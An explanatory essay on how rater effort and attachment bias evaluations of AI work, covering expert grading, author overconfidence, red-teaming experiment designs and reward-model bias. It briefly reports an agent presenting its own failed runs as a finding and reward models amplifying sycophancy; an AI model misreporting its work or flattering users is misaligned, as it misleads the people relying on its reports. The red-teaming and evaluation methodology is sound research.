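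An uninvested expert could have solved each problem before any agent saw it. This would have caught errors that the moderators' procedure can miss. The moderators went back to the authors when an agent's answer differed from the key, so they would have counted a mistake that the agent and the author shared as a success. Independent solutions would have taken a lot of expert time, however. The black-string problem took one of the original authors a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that it would have taken other qualified experts several days before the current AI agents existed. Having experts solve the problems would also have given Chandra and colleagues measured times instead of estimates.

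The one problem no agent solved shows how a writer's knowledge can create difficulty. It gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The writer of such a problem starts from the equation, and so knows something the solver can't easily work out. The intended solution also involves some play on the wording. Chandra and colleagues say they could probably lower the agents' scores by writing more problems of this kind, but chose not to.

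### Judging AI at one's own job

When Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, the graders were judging the kind of work they are paid to do. The project grew out of an attempt by Anson Ho, one of its researchers, to get AI agents to do his job. He judged that they failed every task, and he described the attempt in an essay for Epoch AI that defended this kind of subjective evaluation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had roughly the information that a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without help.

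In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a newer round in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Epoch graded this work by hand, against its own standards. In their summary of the October round, Hong and colleagues don't identify the graders or say whether the graders knew which work came from an AI. Staff who know the job are good at spotting bad results, but they also have reasons to judge an AI's work as bad, because they have spent years learning to do these tasks and a passing grade would mean that a machine can do them instead.

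Some of the faults would be obvious to anyone. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented those failures as a finding about the models. Other faults involve taste. Hong and colleagues call a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 cluttered and one by an Epoch designer clean and simple. Readers may well agree, but the staff had developed the house style the AI was supposed to match.

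Epoch's staff dropped one task, basic chart-making, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and they now partly automate it. People determined to protect their work would be unlikely to do that, although a chore may be easier to give up than a task they are proud of.

An outside designer or editor could have provided a missing comparison by scoring unlabeled work by AI and by employees against the same checklist. A score of 65 or 82 percent means less if Epoch's own staff would sometimes get 90. The outsider's scores would also show whether employees grade all work more strictly than outsiders do, or only AI work.

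Experienced judges who don't know the source will often choose an AI's work over a colleague's. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared AI reviews of unpublished research with reviews by well-paid experts. The editors preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. This doesn't contradict the verdicts on the agents' papers, because reviewing a paper is a different job from doing the research.

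### What researchers expect of their own papers

There is much better evidence on how researchers judge their own work than on how they judge a rival's. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021 to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. The median of the 9,907 estimates was 70 percent, even though they had been told in the question that the conference had accepted about 21 percent of papers in recent years. The conference accepted 25.8 percent that year.

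Authors who gave their paper a chance of up to 35 percent were about right. Above that, the estimates had no relation to the outcome, so a paper whose author was 90 percent sure did no better than one whose author was 50 percent sure. Rastogi and colleagues measured the errors with the Brier score:

Brier score = (estimated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for an accepted paper and 0 for a rejected one, and lower scores are better. If a quarter of papers are accepted, an author who always says 25 percent will average 0.19, and one who always says 50 percent will average 0.25. Male authors averaged 0.40 and female authors 0.44, both worse than if they had always said 50 percent.

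The survey didn't measure effort, so it can't show whether the months of work behind each paper caused this optimism. People choose to submit papers they think are good, and may be wrong about some of them. They may also be optimistic about anything that affects their careers. Comparing coauthors is a better test, because the first author has usually done far more of the work than the last. If effort causes the optimism, first authors should be more confident than last authors about the same paper.

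Authors did better at ranking their own papers. When authors had submitted several, their ranking by scientific contribution disagreed with the conference's decisions about a third of the time. Coauthors who ranked the same papers disagreed with each other about as often. So when authors and reviewers disagreed, the reviewers weren't necessarily right, and an author's high opinion of a rejected paper may sometimes be fair.

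Overrating one's own paper could plausibly lead to underrating other people's, though it doesn't always. The people who entered the AI art competition, for example, inflated only their own scores. Rastogi and colleagues quote a researcher named Anderson, who suggested half-jokingly that reviewers whose own papers were narrowly rejected assume the bar must be higher than their own excellent work, and so reject more of everyone else's. A researcher who grades an AI's paper against an inflated memory of their own would make the same mistake.

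### The experts may be right

The months of work that could bias an expert also teach them the subject. Nguyen knew why a few failed signals don't prove that no signal exists, presumably because he had been looking for one himself. A reviewer who had spent only an afternoon on the problem might have accepted the agent's conclusion, particularly since it came with many careful checks.

This defense is stronger for faults than for merits. Others can check an error that an expert points out, but they mostly have to take the expert's word that a result isn't interesting or a method is unpromising. Loyalty to one's own approach could do the most damage in these judgments. The study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that loyalty, because its agents began with ideas much like the authors' own and then failed to develop them. A better test would use an agent that answers the question well with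 an approach the authors had considered and rejected.

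## Separating effort from its confounds, and reducing its influence

A company that logs how long its raters work can easily check whether those who worked longer gave higher scores, but this is a weak test of effort justification because most of the reasons people work longer on something also affect the score they give it.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

Several of these reasons come up in nearly every rating job:

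| Common cause | How it affects effort | How it affects the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the item | Harder items take longer | AI models may do worse on them, or people may find the results more impressive |
| The rater's skill | Skilled people finish easy items sooner | They notice more errors |
| Care | Careful people check more | They find faults that others miss |
| Pay | A flat fee per item rewards haste | A bonus for success rewards high scores |
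| Liking for the output | People spend longer on things they like | They score them higher |

Effort justification would add another link, from the effort itself to the rating. A correlation between time and scores combines all of these links, some of which work in opposite directions.

Difficulty can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose people make pictures with an image generator and score them from 0 to 10. A bowl of fruit takes a few attempts and a crowded market takes many, and people find the markets more impressive:

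| Picture | Attempts | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two bowls of fruit | 2 each | 4 and 6 |
| Two bowls of fruit | 4 each | 4 and 6 |
| Two crowded markets | 8 each | 6 and 8 |
| Two crowded markets | 10 each | 6 and 8 |

The fruit bowls that took four attempts scored the same as the ones that took two, and extra attempts made no difference to the markets' scores either. Yet across all eight pictures, the correlation between attempts and scores is 0.67, and each extra attempt appears to add 0.3 points. If people had preferred the simple pictures by the same margin, the correlation would have been −0.67.

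Psychologists and economists have made this mistake with real data. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) had 25 people choose repeatedly between a selfish and a generous way to split money. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. People decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and the experiment included more choices where the selfish option was clearly more attractive. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each person preferred one option, so the faster times don't show that selfishness comes more naturally.

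They then repeated a well-known experiment in which people who decided quickly had contributed more to a shared pot. They could reproduce, remove or reverse that correlation by changing how much a contribution cost.

Researchers can adjust for difficulty if they have a good measure of it, as they could here by comparing fruit bowls only with other fruit bowls. Adjusting for skill is harder. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people with higher intelligence scores were faster on simple tests but slower on hard ones, so skill doesn't change the time taken by a fixed amount.

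Liking is the hardest confound to handle because it can come before the effort or after it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that annotators quickly form an overall opinion of a response, and that those who dislike it then find more errors in it. Someone who likes a picture from the start may also keep polishing it, and researchers who ignore this will attribute the high score to the polishing. But effort justification works by making people like the result more, so researchers who adjust for how much people like the finished picture remove the effect they are looking for.

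### Assigning the work at random

Random assignment avoids these problems, because careful, skilled and generous people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. For red-teaming, an experiment could go like this:

1. The researchers write one mildly harmful chatbot reply, which every participant will eventually receive.
2. They randomly assign each participant to a chatbot that refuses twice before giving the reply, or to one that refuses ten times.
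3. Participants try to get a harmful reply, without knowing that the refusals follow a script.
4. Everyone scores the same reply from 0 to 4, using the same written criteria.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' average scores.

Some participants will quit, probably more after the eighth refusal than after the first. If the researchers exclude them from the analysis, the people left in the hard group will be the keenest, which is the problem random assignment was meant to solve. It would be better to show the reply to people who quit and ask them to score it anyway.

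The number of participants depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, a significance level of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 is the cutoff for a two-tailed test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 people per group. A difference of 0.38, Pelled's corrected average for the IKEA effect, would require about 109 per group. A difference of 0.1 would require 1,568, four times as many as a difference of 0.2.

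Asking each person to score several replies would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of replies, because a generous person tends to be generous every time. The design effect accounts for this and equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scores each person gives and ρ is the correlation between them. With five scores each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The researchers would then need about 173 people per group (392 × 2.2 / 5) instead of 392, and their result wouldn't depend on a single reply.

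A study of this size is feasible. Beck and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 2,750 people for their experiment on correcting AI errors, allowing for a design effect of 1.25, and recruited enough. They also asked about attitudes toward AI a week before the task, in what looked like an unrelated survey, so that the questions would be less likely to influence how people worked. Researchers studying effort could do the same with questions about how much people enjoy red-teaming.

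### One transcript, two raters

A weakness of the scripted experiment is that participants who meet ten refusals learn that the chatbot is hard to break, and they may reasonably take this into account when they score its reply. To find out how much experiencing the refusals firsthand matters, researchers could have someone who took no part in the conversation read each finished transcript and score the reply. The nearest existing design is the art competition run by Lima and colleagues, in which both the people who made the images and outsiders rated them.

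A simple comparison of authors and readers can't isolate effort, because authors also feel that the attack is theirs and know what they were trying to do. The solution is to combine the two designs, by randomly assigning the number of refusals and having both an author and a reader score every transcript. The average scores might look like this:

| | Two refusals | Ten refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 2.2 | 2.9 |
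| Readers | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In this invented example, readers score the reply 0.4 points higher after ten refusals, perhaps because it looks like a bigger achievement. Authors score it 0.7 points higher, so the other 0.3 points come from having done the work instead of reading about it. Authors know their own intentions in both columns, so that knowledge shouldn't affect the result. Pride could still contribute if people feel prouder of an attack that took longer.

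Contrast could contribute too, since almost any reply might seem good after ten refusals. To check, the researchers could have authors score an unrelated transcript immediately afterward. If contrast is responsible, that score should rise as well.

The combined design needs many more people. It compares two differences, each of which is uncertain, so detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in total. The number needed would be somewhat lower, because an author and a reader who score the same transcript will partly agree, which removes some of the noise.

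### Rating the same thing again later

A cheaper option is to ask the same people to score their own work again after a few weeks, without telling them whose it is. If their mood at the time inflated the first score, the second should be lower. But scores also change for reasons unrelated to effort, so researchers need something to compare the change with.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, show how to do this. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a set of AI-generated research ideas on two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. Each set also included the same human-written idea from the researcher's field. The participants didn't know it would be repeated.

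Their two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 for us to be confident that the change was more than noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but with 63 people this could easily have been chance.

The repeated idea also kept the researchers from wrongly concluding that the AI ideas had improved in the second round. They had used the first ratings to choose better ideas for that round, and the new ideas seemed to score higher. The improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in the repeated idea's score.

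A study of red-teamers could use a stranger's transcript in the same way. Suppose red-teamers' scores for their own attacks fell from 3.0 to 2.4 over a month, while their scores for the stranger's attack fell from 2.0 to 1.8. Only the 0.4-point difference between the two drops would need an explanation.

However, authors' scores could still be biased even if they didn't fall. Dissonance, unlike contrast, should have a lasting effect, so it could keep the scores too high indefinitely. Removing the names may also make little difference. People who put together dozens of similar shoes soon forgot which ones they had made, but a physicist will recognize a problem that took her two days to write. Re-rating is therefore most useful for short, repetitive work, and it still needs an outsider's score for comparison.

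### What a shared bias would do to a reward model

The standard formula for fitting reward models, called the Bradley-Terry model, also shows how a bias gets into the scores. If A and B are two responses with true scores r(A) and r(B), and raters have a bias toward A, then:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + bias))

If responses A and B are equally good and the bias toward A is 0.2, the probability that the rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or 55 percent. A reward model that fits these choices will score A about 0.2 higher than B, as if A were better.

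Hiring more raters would only make the developer more certain of a preference that has nothing to do with quality. With 100 independent judgments, the observed share would typically be within about 5 percentage points of 55 percent, and with 10,000 it would be within half a point. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking annotations, addresses the same problem. When several judges confirm a label, the label may be right, or all the judges may favor longer answers. The method is to keep both explanations open and look for a check that would tell them apart, instead of treating each agreement as fresh evidence.

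In practice, only some judgments would be biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a worked example for a different bias, in which raters under prolonged stress come to prefer emotionally supportive answers. If 20 percent of judgments shift by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves from 50 to 53 percent, and the difference in reward moves by 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the shift.

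Training can then enlarge a small difference. When developers adjust a language model to earn higher rewards, they usually add a penalty for straying too far from its original behavior. For idealized training, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the change in the odds of one response over another as:

change in odds = e^(difference in reward / strength of the penalty)

With a difference of 0.2 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that originally gave A and B equally often would then give A 88 percent of the time.

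Some evidence suggests that this happens with flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of these questions, the reward models scored responses that agreed with the user higher on average than responses that corrected the user. When the researchers generated more responses to those questions and kept the one with the highest reward, that response agreed with the user more often.

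An effort bias would carry over to the reward model only if the responses it favored had something in common, because developers don't give the reward model data on how hard anyone worked. If raters favor whatever they worked on, and the kind of response they worked on varies from pair to pair, most of the bias cancels out. It would persist if, for example, the replies that take longest to elicit also tend to be vague. A reward model trained to detect harm might then learn to treat vagueness as harmful.

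### Letting someone else judge

The most direct remedy is to have one person produce the output and another judge it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would also reduce flattery. Raters who hold a misconception expressed in a prompt tend to prefer answers that agree with it, and the person most likely to hold it is the one who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, but a developer could by having prompt writers and other people label the same pairs of answers and training a reward model on each set of labels.

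Having people other than the author score an attack takes extra labor. If a red-teamer spends an hour on an attack and three readers each take ten minutes to score it, the total labor goes up by half. Sending the readers a random tenth of the attacks would add only 5 percent. That would be enough to estimate how generously authors score their own attacks on average, though not to correct any particular score.

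Readers should give their scores before they see the author's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw an automated system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. A colleague's score could well influence readers similarly. Independent scoring is slower, and according to the same article, people find it hard to reduce a long response to a single number when the criteria are complex.

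The choice of readers matters as well. *STAR* (2024) compared judgments of red-teaming conversations from people inside and outside the demographic group that the attack concerned. Members of the group thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken a rule in 45 percent of conversations, compared with 38 percent for other people. For hate speech, the figures were 50 and 40 percent. These people were judging attacks they hadn't written, so effort spent on the attacks can't explain the gap. If attackers mostly belong to one group and readers to another, a difference like this could easily be mistaken for an effect of effort.

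Developers should publish the author's score alongside the reader's instead of replacing it. The choice of whose judgments to count can greatly change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harmful prompts, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of the prompts. Someone who sees only the final verdict can't tell how much it depends on such a choice. Publishing both scores takes almost no extra work once a project has collected them, although companies may not want to publicize how much their raters disagree.

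### Fixing the criteria first

Vague criteria make it easy for an invested rater to count a near miss as a success. Writing down the criteria before anyone starts work would prevent this, but people often don't know what their criteria are until they have seen some outputs.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners grade lists of names that an AI model had extracted from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two practitioners at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Some people changed their earlier grades, but one gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to be consistent with their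 previous decisions.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs. Nine people is a small sample, but other researchers have seen the same thing. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts who had written criteria from their own knowledge revised them after reading the models' outputs. Because of this drift, the scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) was built to derive its criteria from the outputs.

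These people hadn't worked to produce the outputs, so a change in criteria isn't a sign of effort justification and may only mean that the rater has learned something. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows* raises the possibility that people instead adjust their criteria to suit their like or dislike of particular outputs. In this way, effort could influence an invested rater's score while the rater appeared to follow the rules.

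A pilot round is a reasonable compromise. Wan and colleagues labeled some chatbot replies, wrote guidelines based on them, and kept the guidelines fixed while labeling the rest. The pilot led to distinctions they might not have thought of in advance. For requests about weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a success if it gave steps to follow, even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm.

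In a red-teaming project, the pilot should use attacks by people who won't take part in the main round, so that nobody shapes the criteria around their own work. This takes a few days and means discarding some data, and new kinds of failure will still turn up later. When they do, the organizers can change the criteria and regrade every attack, including those nobody has asked them to reconsider. Regrading everything is tedious, but regrading just the near misses could raise the success rate and never lower it.

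### Paying for time

Paying red-teamers by the hour removes the financial reason to exaggerate success. If the dissonance account is right, hourly pay should also reduce effort justification, though it wouldn't reduce contrast effects.

Hourly pay rewards slowness, so organizers have to set time limits or check on people's work. They may also lose skilled attackers who expect to earn more from prizes. Beck and colleagues' bonus didn't make people more accurate, which suggests that projects could drop bonuses from simple checking tasks without losing much accuracy. But a large reward may well attract people who can find new ways to break a chatbot, and organizers can keep such rewards if someone else confirms each success.

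### What outsiders don't know

The main objection is that the person who made something may be the best judge of it. A stranger reading a cover letter doesn't know which job the applicant is proudest of, and may praise a paragraph that gets it wrong.

The best evidence for the objection comes from search engines. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, asked paid assessors to contribute searches they had once made for their own purposes, and collected 23,530. Later, the owner of each search and up to five other people compared two lists of results for it. Nothing on the screen indicated whose search it was. In five experiments, the researchers had made one list worse than the other, and they calculated how many assessors it would take to detect the difference:

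| How the worse list differed | Owners needed | Other people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Results 42 to 50 in place of results 12 to 20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two results near the top swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| One slightly worse result added to a list of mediocre ones | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results for the same search without its third word | 24 | 43 |

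Owners were better at picking the good list in the first, second and last experiments, while the differences in the other two were not statistically significant. The last experiment shows why ownership matters, since someone who searched for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" knows how important "Mastercard" is and other people have to guess.

This shows that the owners knew something useful, which is a reason to ask them. It doesn't show that makers are free from bias, because the owners had typed only a few words and hadn't produced either list, so attachment to their own work gave them no reason to favor either. They might still overrate something they had spent a day on.

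Outsiders' ignorance also matters less for comparing systems than for judging individual items. Chouldechova and Mease cite an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees, who found that comparisons of search systems changed little when the people judging the results hadn't written the topics. Outsiders may misjudge individual items but still rank the systems correctly, provided that their mistakes don't favor one system. Expertise can make up for some of what outsiders don't know. In another study that Chouldechova and Mease describe, topic writers agreed more closely with outside experts than with outsiders who had no special knowledge.

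Expertise helps less when the question is about the author's own state of mind. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions authors said they had expressed in a text with the emotions other people saw in it. The other people did poorly, though better when they were demographically similar to the author.

Organizers can give outsiders some of the missing knowledge. A red-teamer could write down the aim of an attack before starting, as the workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study did, and afterwards point out the sentences that matter. An outsider would score the transcript first without these notes and then with them. If the second score is closer to the red-teamer's, the red-teamer probably knew something the outsider had missed.

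The notes could also persuade the reader. When Palta and colleagues showed people arguments, the arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible. The notes should therefore say what the author wanted and where to look, but not whether the attack worked.

The objection holds when the score is meant to measure whether the output suits the person who asked for it. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot writes useful cover letters should ask the applicants, and use strangers mainly to check whether the applicants are too generous. The objection fails when the score is meant to measure what the output could do in the world. If a chatbot has given instructions for making a poison, a chemist who has never seen the conversation can judge the danger better than a red-teamer who spent an hour getting the answer but can't tell whether it would work.
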